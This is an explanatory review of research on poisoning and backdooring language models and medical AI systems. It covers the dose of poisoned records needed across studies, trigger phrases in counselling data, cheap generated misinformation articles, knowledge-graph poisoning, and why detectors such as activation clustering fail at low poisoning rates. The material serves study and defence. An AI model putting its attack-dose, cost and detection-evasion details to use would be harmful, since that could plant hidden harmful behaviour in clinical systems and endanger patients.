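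L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With 100 poisoned examples and the same clean data, L is 0.06. In this model, clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned examples but can't replace them. In the experiment, the backdoor appeared only with about 500 or more poisoned lists.

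The effect also occurs in a small image classifier, which is closer to a medical scanner's software than a language model is. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to the corner of 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They trained the classifier on these and on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. It then read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although none of these digits had been poisoned in training. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The patch worked almost every time on the digits they had poisoned, with or without the clean data, so the clean data extended an existing backdoor to other digits.

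The earlier calculation of a trigger's weight leaves this out because it treats clean records as having no effect on the trigger. In practice, clean records can also change how much of the planted behaviour the model attributes to things other than the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a related effect, in which clean data kept the backdoor hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models set off the attack on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

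Adding unrelated clean data mostly didn't strengthen the attack, and in the German experiment it had no effect. Clarke and colleagues also found that more clean data weakened the attack again once the poisoning rate was so low that a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. A dataset of a million records with 250 poisoned, trained in batches of 32, would be far below that point. Their experiments show that testing suspicious records on their own can miss what those records will do in a full dataset. But they used small models and did not include pretraining, so they don't show that adding scans to a hospital archive would strengthen an attack.

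### How much planted text reaches the model

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. An attacker on the open web has to get it past the developer's crawlers and filters first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would survive if someone planted text in website comments. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of three steps:

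- 3.4% of web pages had a comment section;
- 71.9% of comments placed there survived when software extracted the page's text;
- 5.5% of those got through the filters for language, quality and so on.

The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try around 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting. However, they simulated the comments instead of posting them and tested only one set of filters, so the true figure could be quite different for another developer. In at least one observed case, junk text did get through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced 36 pages of machine-made nonsense that a public web crawl had captured, and found one of them in FineWeb, a widely used training collection.

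Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, random gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' poison survived in only 1.2% of documents, while false claims in fluent English survived in 65.3%. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence that a small number of poisoned documents is enough, is therefore one of the easiest to remove by accident.

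Graf and colleagues then trained models on planted claims that one company was better than a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. This was the only attack among the pretraining experiments here that used no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.001% of tokens, the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction training, the gap shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Larger models generally kept less of the effect after this stage, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they were more likely to keep the backdoor, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

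The study set its doses by rate, but the results allow a rough comparison by count. A 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were each trained on between 260,000 and 285,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the rates differed tenfold. The comparison is only suggestive because the models also differed in size. But the result fits the theory, since ordinary web text presumably contains few direct comparisons that would counteract the planted ones.

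### What carries over to medicine

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers in German after a trigger | 50 to 90 enough |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 too few, 250 enough |
| Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answers in German after a name, learned from number lists | About 500 enough, with 100,000 clean lists |
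| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Extra malicious command after a date | Under 750 too few, usually enough from 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining and later training | Malicious command after a trigger | 2,500 too few for more than 1.4% success |

Earlier studies of fine-tuning widen the range further. Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to give chosen words a negative meaning. Rando and Tramèr found that a general backdoor required poisoning at least about 5% of human feedback.

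Collecting more data does not reliably protect a hospital's model if the attacker uses an artificial trigger that never occurs in clean records. The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning a language model on up to 100,000 records, a realistic number for a hospital adapting an existing model to its own notes. Hospital records also resemble one another in format and content, so they could serve as the closely matched clean data that helped the attack in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

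The number 250 itself does not carry over, particularly to images. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents contained 400 to 900 random tokens, so 250 documents trained the model to predict between 100,000 and 225,000 of them. A chest X-ray in a training set like the one described earlier has at most 14 labels. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could be sure of getting a single web page into the data could simply make the page longer, but someone who plants an X-ray has no equivalent option.

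Almost all of these attacks also need a trigger in the input, and none makes a model miss a common disease in ordinary patients. Graf and colleagues' untriggered attack comes closest, but it changed the opinions a model expressed on a question that clean text seldom addresses, whereas a pneumonia detector gets correctly labelled cases of pneumonia throughout its training.

Graf and colleagues' multiplication would be useful in a hospital, with different steps. Suppose that 80% of the images an attacker plants in the PACS reach the training set, and half of those receive the label the attacker needs. The attacker would then have to plant 625 images to get 250 useful ones. These percentages are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

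In the experiments where a backdoor faded during later clean training, the researchers had stopped training the model on poisoned data. These findings are less reassuring for a hospital that retrains on its whole archive, because every round would use the planted records again until someone found and removed them.

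## Experiments on medical language models

In general language models, researchers have mostly planted behaviours that clean text never contradicts, such as writing gibberish after a trigger. A false claim about a vaccine or drug, however, has to compete with true statements on the same subject elsewhere in the training data. Experiments on medical models have produced very different estimates of how much poisoned data this takes. One study found that models gave harmful answers more often when only 0.001% of the training text was false. In another, some effects kept growing until about three quarters of the training examples were poisoned.

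### False articles in a pretraining set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues poisoned The Pile, a widely used public collection of text for training language models. They first sorted its sources by whether an outsider could add misinformation to them. Papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection, go through peer review, but anyone can publish a web page that the Common Crawl archive then copies. Most of The Pile's medical content came from PubMed, and a significant part of the rest from Common Crawl.

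The researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of The Pile's documents mention at least one of those 60 topics. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 50,000 false articles for each field, 5,000 for each topic under attack, averaging 600 tokens each. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

One experiment compared a clean model with six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens. False articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens in the poisoned models' training data. At 1%, that is 314 million tokens, so each of a model's 50,000 false articles would have appeared about ten times in its training data.

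The researchers tested the models with short openings that contained no trigger, such as the name of a condition followed by the word "treatment", and reviewed hundreds of the continuations by hand. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, about other medical subjects.

The researchers then lowered the rate in steps. They also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on 104.7 billion tokens. They found a significant rise in harmful answers at rates as low as 0.001%. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes them as equating that rate with one million tokens of vaccine misinformation among 100 billion, or 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

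That dose increased harmful content by 4.8%. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% would be too small to detect in a few hundred passages. Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 4% of the time if the poison did nothing. TechSpot puts the share of answers with incorrect information at just over 7%. The effect therefore becomes detectable at roughly 2,000 articles. This attack would count as a failure by the 80% threshold that Souly and colleagues used for some of their fine-tuning attacks, but five extra harmful answers in every hundred could still hurt many patients if the model were widely used.

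Alber and colleagues also estimated that an attack on LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They scaled up from 2,000 articles because LLaMA 2's training set is about 20 times larger, which assumes that success depends on the proportion of training data that is poisoned. If it depended on the number of poisoned articles, 2,000 would be enough for LLaMA 2 as well. They did not train a model of that size to test the assumption.

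The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which include exam questions and questions about research abstracts. Models this small probably do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall. A larger model's scores could fall further, but poisoning would still barely change them if few of the benchmark's questions touched the affected topics.

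Alber and colleagues tried three ways to repair the models, and none brought a significant improvement. They told the model with 0.001% poison to follow the best evidence, and in a separate test gave it relevant abstracts from a pool of 23 million. They also fine-tuned a model with 0.1% poison on 16,407 medical questions and answers. However, a test that only just detected the original rise in harmful answers could easily miss a partial reduction. They add that they had not trained their models to follow instructions, which limits how much an instruction or an extra abstract can help.

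### Screening answers with a knowledge graph

A filter on the model's output worked better. It uses a knowledge graph, which stores medical facts as links between pairs of concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. The graph in this study held 416,302 links among 21,706 concepts. The filter checks an answer in three steps.

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer into simple statements, each consisting of two concepts and the relation between them.
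2. A smaller language model finds the closest match for each part in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. If the graph has no such link, the filter flags the statement. It reverses the result for negative statements, so a denial that aspirin treats a bleeding stroke passes because the graph has no link saying that it does.

The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If a model gave harmful answers 7% of the time and the filter made errors at the same rates as in the test, roughly nine in ten of the answers it flagged would be harmless.

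An attacker could also target the graph, which software compiled from papers in PubMed. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed how easily one false paper can distort a graph built this way. Their own graph drew on 3,818,528 papers and covered 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. A separate program used it to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease.

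Scorpius simulates an attacker who wants to make a particular drug look relevant to a particular disease. It searches for a missing link that would raise the drug's rank without looking suspicious, then generates a false abstract to support it. With one false abstract each, 71.3% of drug–disease pairs moved from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

This is a poisoning rate of about 0.00003%. An attack can work at such a low rate because the software adds a link whenever it finds one in a paper, and real papers seldom state that a given drug does not treat a given disease. Millions of genuine papers therefore do little to counteract the false one. Larger and more varied graphs were more resistant, and strict screening of suspicious links weakened the attack. Rare and newly introduced drugs were easier to promote. Raising a drug's rank for every disease at once was much harder.

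Yang, Xu and colleagues poisoned a graph and its ranking program, so their result does not show how many documents are needed to corrupt a language model. Their result means that a hospital relying on a knowledge graph to catch false answers has to protect the graph as well.

### Fine-tuning on patient notes

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked models during fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records from the same Boston hospital as the X-rays described earlier. They used 1,000 notes for training and 200 for testing.

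For each note, the researchers generated a normal and a harmful answer to each of three requests: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, combined ibuprofen with warfarin (which raises the risk of bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The requests used in testing contained no trigger.

The table shows how often two of the models gave each recommendation after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned answers.

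| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

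The other models, including the medical model PMC-Llama 13B, shifted in the same directions. All of them also behaved similarly on patient summaries from a different source.

The effect of poisoning should be measured against a model fine-tuned on clean answers, because fine-tuning changes behaviour even when the data are sound. Llama 2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8.0% of patients before fine-tuning, 86.6% after clean fine-tuning and 2.5% after poisoned fine-tuning. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would make the attack's effect look small, at 5.5 percentage points instead of 84.1.

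Yang, Jin and colleagues then varied the proportion of poisoned answers in the training set. Harmful recommendations became more common as the proportion rose. For CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off at around 75%, or about 750 of the 1,000 notes, while for the vaccine and ultrasound it kept growing. Because the training set stayed the same size, the number of poisoned notes rose with their proportion, so the experiment can't show what effect 750 poisoned notes would have among 100,000 clean ones.

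The 75% figure marks the point beyond which more poison added little, so it is also not a minimum in the sense used earlier. An attacker might be satisfied with much less. For example, an attacker who wanted a hospital to order a few more scans would not need nearly every patient to get one.

The researchers judged the poisoned GPT-4o models about as capable as the clean ones on three medical benchmarks. Most of the differences were small, but the model trained to discourage vaccination scored 69.9% on one benchmark, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart, and the model trained to prescribe the dangerous combination scored 61.2% on another, against 67.7%. Both gaps are at least three times their standard error. A developer might notice them by comparing the poisoned model with a clean version, but probably not without one.

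Rewording the input with GPT-4o reduced the attack's success rate on fine-tuned GPT-4o by an average of about 43 percentage points. When the attacker had also used reworded prompts in training, rewording changed it by only about 10 points. GPT-4 could not reliably tell harmful answers from normal ones.

In this threat model, the attacker fine-tunes the model and then distributes it, so they control the whole training set and can easily poison 75% of it. A hospital employee who could alter only some of the notes would find that share very hard to reach.

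An earlier study of an attack on a clinical model can't be used to estimate a minimum, because it does not report the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, a biomedical language model, to include unsuitable drugs and procedures in its answers about breast cancer. One poisoned version recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, for diarrhoea. The planted terms appeared much more often in the poisoned models' answers than in the clean models'. Das and colleagues call the planted term a "trigger word", but it appears in the model's answer and the questions are ordinary, so the attack is untriggered in the sense used here.

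They also edited BioGPT's weights directly. Han and colleagues took the same approach in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changing 1.1% of a model's weights to plant false medical facts. Such attacks need access to the model itself and use no poisoned records.

### Counselling conversations with a trigger

In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) planted a backdoor in models that act as psychological counsellors. The attackers are two people who contribute conversations to a training dataset, one as the patient and the other as the counsellor. They control what they write to each other, but not the rest of the data or the training.

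The trigger is a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate". Patients supply it themselves, so the attackers need no access to the model's input after training. Those who use it are likely to be among the most vulnerable patients.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on two Chinese counselling datasets, adding between 100 and 500 poisoned conversations. The simplest version of the attack counted as successful if the model's first reply after the trigger recommended an antidepressant by name. Any named antidepressant counted, so the results don't show that an attacker could promote one particular product.

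Depending on the model and dataset, the attack succeeded 8% to 19% of the time with 100 poisoned conversations, 44% to 69% with 200, and 82% to 92% with 500. The clean models never named an antidepressant in the same situations, and the poisoned ones rarely did so without the trigger. Of Abtahi and colleagues' range of 100 to 500 records, 100 was therefore too few for a reliable attack here, but 500 was enough.

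Xia and colleagues report a poisoning rate of under 0.6% even with 500 poisoned conversations, because they count individual exchanges and only one exchange in each poisoned conversation carries the attack. The poisoned conversations made up 9.5% of all conversations in one training set and 17.3% in the other. The lower figure is correct by their definition, but it makes the attack look much smaller than it would to a hospital counting records.

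It is unclear from these results whether the count or the rate of poisoned conversations matters more. One dataset has twice as many clean conversations as the other, yet 500 poisoned ones worked about equally well in both, which suggests that the count matters more. But in an English dataset, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time with just 137 poisoned conversations, a number the researchers chose to match the ratio of poisoned to clean conversations in the larger Chinese dataset with 500 poisoned. This result is more consistent with the rate mattering more, although the language and style of the conversations also differed.

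A more gradual attack led the patient towards a named drug over three replies. It succeeded 57% to 66% of the time with 500 poisoned conversations.

In another version, the model talked with a simulated patient for 15 replies. A reply counted if it guided the patient towards professional assessment, therapy or medication. With 500 poisoned conversations, the poisoned models gave such replies 75% to 93% of the time, compared with 43% to 67% for clean models given the same conversation histories. Suggesting professional help to a desperate person is often good counselling, so only the difference between the models, 8 to 50 percentage points, can be attributed to the attack.

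Two rule-based content filters rejected none of the poisoned conversations, and an AI safety model rejected at most 0.6%. In one of the poisoned Llama models, the single-reply attack succeeded 84% of the time without defences. One form of safety training after the attack reduced the success rate to 51%, but with another form it was 85%.

All of these conversations were simulated, and GPT-4o helped both write the poisoned ones and judge the results. The figures measure how the models respond, and real patients might react differently.

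### How much the trigger matters

Yang, Jin and colleagues may have needed such a large share of poisoned examples because their attack had no trigger. With a trigger, a model can learn the planted behaviour alongside the correct one, because the trigger shows which applies. In their mixed training sets, nothing in a patient's note indicated whether the answer would be clean or poisoned, so the model got conflicting answers to the same question. A model that reproduced the pattern in its training data would give the harmful answer about as often as that answer appeared there, so the share of poisoned examples would matter most.

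But untriggered attacks do not always need a large share of the training data. Alber and colleagues found a small effect at 0.001% of tokens. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu found a much larger effect on direct answers. They trained eight general language models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, using 1,000 statements per fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96% to 100% of the time. With 500 statements per fact, two of the smaller models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

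Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on 100 passages from misleading Facebook posts about arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. These passages made up 1.76% of the training text. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson.

The models had presumably learned the real capitals during pretraining, but the later training repeated only the false ones. The results in *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) look more like those for the patient notes. The researchers continued pretraining on facts paired with false versions, at a range of poisoning rates. When the rate was between 50% and 100%, more than 55% of answers flipped.

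The amount of clean data that contradicts the attack may therefore matter more than the trigger. A false claim about a subject rarely mentioned in the other training data has much the same advantage as a rare trigger, but a false claim about whether patients should have a COVID-19 vaccine competes with every clean note on the same question.

These experiments can't settle the question because they also differ in their models, tasks and training stages. A direct test would repeat the vaccine experiment with a trigger phrase added to the poisoned notes and nothing else changed. Part of the gap also comes from differences in how researchers measure success. Raising the rate of harmful answers by five percentage points is much easier than reversing a model's advice for most patients.

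Planting a false fact is also easier than changing a decision based on it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among a group of cities, and a fixed rule picked a city from the answers. Models trained on false statements almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but in the game the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

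However, the game's overall accuracy fell by up to 26 points, because conflicting answers often made the rule pick a third city. If medical models behave similarly, a model that states a false fact about a drug might still prescribe correctly, or it might make a prescribing error that looks unrelated to the poison. Alber and colleagues measured harmful statements, whereas Yang, Jin and colleagues trained their models directly on harmful recommendations.

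### The medical experiments compared

The rates below are shares of whole records, except for the pretraining study, which counts tokens.

| Study | Target behaviour | Trigger | Poisoning count | Poisoning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Harmful statements about vaccines | None | About 2,000 articles | 0.001% of tokens | Harmful answers rise by 4.8 points |
| Yang, Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Advice against a COVID-19 vaccine | None | 1,000 notes | 100% | Recommendations fall from 99.5% to 20.4% |
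| Yang, Jin and colleagues, varied doses | Unneeded CT scans and X-rays | None | About 750 notes | 75% | Effect levels off |
| Xia and colleagues, lowest dose | Recommending a named antidepressant | Phrase for despair | 100 conversations | 2% to 4% | 8% to 19% |
| Xia and colleagues, highest dose | Recommending a named antidepressant | Phrase for despair | 500 conversations | 9.5% to 17.3% | 82% to 92% |
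| Das and colleagues | Unsuitable treatments in breast cancer answers | None | Not given | Not given | Planted terms appear more often |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues | Higher rank for a drug in a knowledge graph | None | 1 abstract | About 0.00003% | 71.3% of pairs move from the top 1,000 to the top ten |

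## Experiments on medical images and patient records

Abtahi and colleagues state that planting a backdoor in an image model takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images, whether the model trains on 10,000 images or 1 million. Those images would make up 2% to 4% of the smaller dataset and 0.02% to 0.04% of the larger one. Experiments on medical data have repeatedly planted backdoors by poisoning a few per cent of the records, sometimes far fewer than 200. But these experiments all used fairly small datasets or high poisoning rates, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a hospital network with a million scans.

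### Missing measurements as a trigger

In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. Their data came from MIMIC-III, the critical-care database that Yang, Jin and colleagues also used. The models receive each patient's first 48 hours as a table, with one row per hour and 17 columns for measurements such as blood pressure. Staff can't record everything in an emergency, so on average 57% of the cells are empty.

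Software fills each gap with the patient's last known value or, if there is none, with a default. It also produces a second table, called a mask, that marks every cell as measured or filled in. Many models train on the mask as well, because it improves their predictions.

The trigger in this attack is one mask. The researchers generated it with a neural network trained on real masks, so that it would look ordinary to a person checking the data. They then deleted or filled in values in some patients' records until the gaps matched the mask, and reversed those patients' labels.

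The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the linear model, the simplest of the four, when 0.4% of the training records were poisoned. An earlier attack, which added noise to the measurements themselves, needed 3% of the records to be poisoned to do as well.

Poisoning 2% of the records lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 0.45 on records that contained the trigger. This score measures how well a model picks out the patients who will die. On records with the trigger, the poisoned models scored below 0.115, which is what random guessing would score because 11.5% of the test patients died. On ordinary records, the score fell by only about 0.01 on average. Poisoning 5% instead of 2% made little difference to the attack.

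Joe and colleagues give their doses as rates, but the counts can be estimated from another study. In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) prepared MIMIC-III for the same prediction, following the same public benchmark, and had 14,068 training records. Nearly the same share of test patients died in both studies, so the two training sets were probably close in size. If so, 0.4% is about 56 records and 2% is about 281.

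Those counts are a larger share of the deaths than of the training data as a whole. To make the models miss deaths, the researchers poisoned only records of patients who had died, which made up 13.5% of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 2%, they relabelled about one death in seven as a survival, and at 5%, more than one in three. At 5%, the models also got worse at predicting death in ordinary patients, which a developer might notice.

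Joe and colleagues also tried to limit the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger worked on lighter patients too. They therefore added the trigger to some lighter patients' records, at a rate of 2.5%, and left those labels correct. This made the attack more selective, though less so for the two simpler models when the aim was to hide deaths. Confining a backdoor to one group may thus require altering more records than letting it affect everyone.

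### Notes, vital signs and heart traces

Lyu and colleagues predicted the same outcome from clinical notes, using short strings of letters as triggers. The attack succeeded 88% to 91% of the time in four language models, and the models' performance on ordinary notes stayed about the same. They do not state how many notes they poisoned, so their result doesn't show the number or share of notes an attacker would need. They also changed the training procedure to make parts of each model focus on the trigger, which an attacker who can only edit notes could not do.

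Success rates in this task are easy to misread because most patients survive. Lyu and colleagues report a 90.3% success rate both for making the model predict survival for patients who died and for making it predict death for patients who survived. But predicting survival for everyone would be right for 88.4% of their test patients, and the poisoned models were right for about 89% of patients whose records had no trigger. The models therefore probably miss many deaths even without the trigger. The 90.3% for survivors is better evidence of a backdoor, because an unpoisoned model would seldom predict that a survivor would die.

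Chang and colleagues used small random changes to the measurements as their trigger. They altered only values that can vary during a stay, such as blood pressure, because a change in a patient's height would look suspicious. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 140 records in a training set the size of Lyu's, the attack succeeded 94% of the time against a logistic regression model. They do not state which outcome the trigger was meant to produce. If it was survival, the success rate might have been nearly as high with an unpoisoned model.

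Chang and colleagues also tried an untriggered attack on the same task, reversing the labels of randomly chosen patients. With 10% of the labels reversed, about 1,400 records, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.6%, while five other models lost less than three percentage points. They conclude that most of the models are robust to this attack. But two of them, a support vector machine and logistic regression, scored 88.5% on clean data, and a model that predicted survival for every patient would score the same if 11.5% of patients died. Accuracy therefore can't show whether those two models became worse at recognising dying patients.

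The same researchers report a rare case of an attack that failed because too little data was poisoned. They trained a neural network on 8,528 electrocardiogram recordings to sort them into four categories. The trigger was a small wave added to a section of the trace, meant to make the network report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. When the wave covered 2% of a recording, the attack's success rate was zero with 1% of the training data poisoned and 97.67% with 5% poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%.

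The training set held at most 8,528 recordings, so 1% was at most 85 recordings and 5% at most 426. The minimum for this attack lies between those two doses, which fits a minimum of 200 to 400 records and a minimum rate of, say, 3% equally well.

### Three images in a very small training set

Backdoor attacks on medical images became harder to see after Nwadike and colleagues used a patch of black pixels as the trigger. Feng and colleagues' FIBA (2022) hid the trigger in an image's frequency content, its mix of coarse and fine patterns. They tested it on images of skin lesions, kidney tumours and endoscopies. Hanif and colleagues' BAPLe (2024) attacked medical foundation models, which are trained on large collections of images and text before developers adapt them to particular tasks.

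BAPLe targets prompt learning, a way to adapt a foundation model using very few images. The developers leave the model unchanged and train only the prompt, a short string of numbers that the model processes together with the name of each possible diagnosis.

In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on four foundation models and six collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides. They used 32 training images per class and poisoned 5% of them, or about three of the 64 images in a task with two classes, such as diseased and healthy. The attack succeeded 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. On ordinary images, the prompt usually worked about as well as a clean prompt, but on one set of X-rays its accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 58.5% for the clean prompt.

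When the training set is small, an attacker needs to poison fewer images, even though they make up a larger share of the data. Three images are 5% of 64, but they would be only 0.03% of 10,000. A hospital that adapts a model with a few dozen images could therefore be vulnerable to someone who alters only a handful. The hospital could also have a specialist check all 64 images, which is impossible with a million.

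The attacker in this experiment has more control than someone who secretly adds three images to a folder. They train the prompt themselves and adjust the trigger at the same time, as a company offering adaptation as a service could. Khan and colleagues also report results for simpler attacks that use a fixed trigger. BadNets, an early method that stamps a patch onto images, succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on X-rays with the model BioMedCLIP, but only 28% to 51% of the time with MedCLIP. FIBA, another of these attacks, succeeded 17% to 73% of the time across all the models and collections.

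Some of these lower rates may come entirely from ordinary errors rather than a backdoor. On one X-ray collection, the clean prompt for MedCLIP was wrong about 40% of the time on images without the trigger, and BadNets' success rate was 37%. There is no result for a clean prompt on images with the trigger, so it is unclear how much of the 37% is due to the backdoor.

A poisoned prompt can also work in a model other than the one it was made for. Prompts made for MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective in BioMedCLIP, though the attack weakened considerably in the other direction. To repair a suspect prompt, Khan and colleagues trained a new one on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the old one. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 5% and 67%.

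### Detecting poisoned X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested two established detection methods on 4,708 chest X-rays, shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The attack added a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels to pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them as normal. With 47 poisoned images (1%), the trained model classified 98.9% of patched pneumonia X-rays as normal, compared with 2.9% for an unpoisoned model.

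These 47 images are far fewer than the 200 at the bottom of Abtahi and colleagues' range for imaging. Ten epochs of training exposed the model to them 470 times in total, also well below the 750 exposures in their argument. However, the patch covers more than 1% of each tiny image, so it may be easier to learn than a small mark on a full-size X-ray.

Both detection methods examine the network's internal response to every training image, one label at a time.

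- **Spectral signatures** finds the direction in which the responses for a label vary most. It then scores each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction. If poisoned images share an unusual response to the trigger, they should score highest.
- **Activation clustering** splits the responses for a label into two groups. It flags the smaller group as poisoned, but only if that group contains at most 35% of the label's images. Without this limit it would flag images under every label, because the method always produces two groups.

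Tamang also averaged the two results into a combined score. The table compares the X-rays with CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs described earlier. For spectral signatures and the combined score, it gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | Poisoned images | Attack success | Spectral signatures, AUROC | Poisoned images that clustering caught | Combined score, AUROC |
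|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 47 (1%) | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 235 (5%) | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 471 (10%) | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs | 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs | 2,500 (5%) | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs | 5,000 (10%) | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

In the photographs, detection failed completely at the highest level of poisoning, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The poisoned images all shared a label with only 5,000 genuine images, so they made up half of the images with that label. Tamang suggests that clustering flagged nothing because the smaller cluster exceeded the 35% limit, but did not confirm how the method had divided the images.

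Tamang found no explanation for the failure of spectral signatures, but one possible cause is the share of images poisoned. When half of a label's images are poisoned, the average response lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both groups are equally far from it and get similar scores.

If the two groups really do correspond to poisoned and clean images, the point at which clustering fails depends on how common the target label is. With k poisoned and n genuine images under the label, the method can flag the poison only while

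k / (n + k) ≤ 0.35,

or while k is at most about 0.54n. The X-ray set had 1,214 genuine normal images, so clustering should fail at about 650 poisoned ones. For 250 poisoned images, the label needs at least 465 genuine images. If a rare diagnosis had only 100, the clean images would be the smaller group, and the method would flag those instead.

Tamang did not test any rate below 1%, so the experiment can't show whether these methods would find 250 poisoned images among a million, and there is reason to doubt that they would. If a fraction f of a label's images share a response that differs from the rest by a distance d, they add f(1 − f)d² to the variance along that direction. The fraction was 3.7% for the 47 X-rays, but it would be 0.25% for 250 poisoned images under a label with 100,000 genuine ones, which would add about 14 times less variance for the same d. Ordinary differences between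 patients or scanners could then easily add more variance than the trigger, and both methods would divide the images by those differences.

Clustering raised no false alarms on clean X-rays, but in two of five runs on clean photographs it flagged at least 3% of the images. At a 3% rate, a million clean scans would produce 30,000 false alarms to check.

Both methods also require the full training set and access to the trained model's internals, and a hospital that buys a finished product may have neither. The patch used here is easy to see and identical in every poisoned image, whereas Feng and colleagues designed FIBA partly to get past existing defences. Khan and colleagues found that images carrying BAPLe's trigger did not form a single cluster, which suggests that activation clustering would also have trouble detecting that attack.

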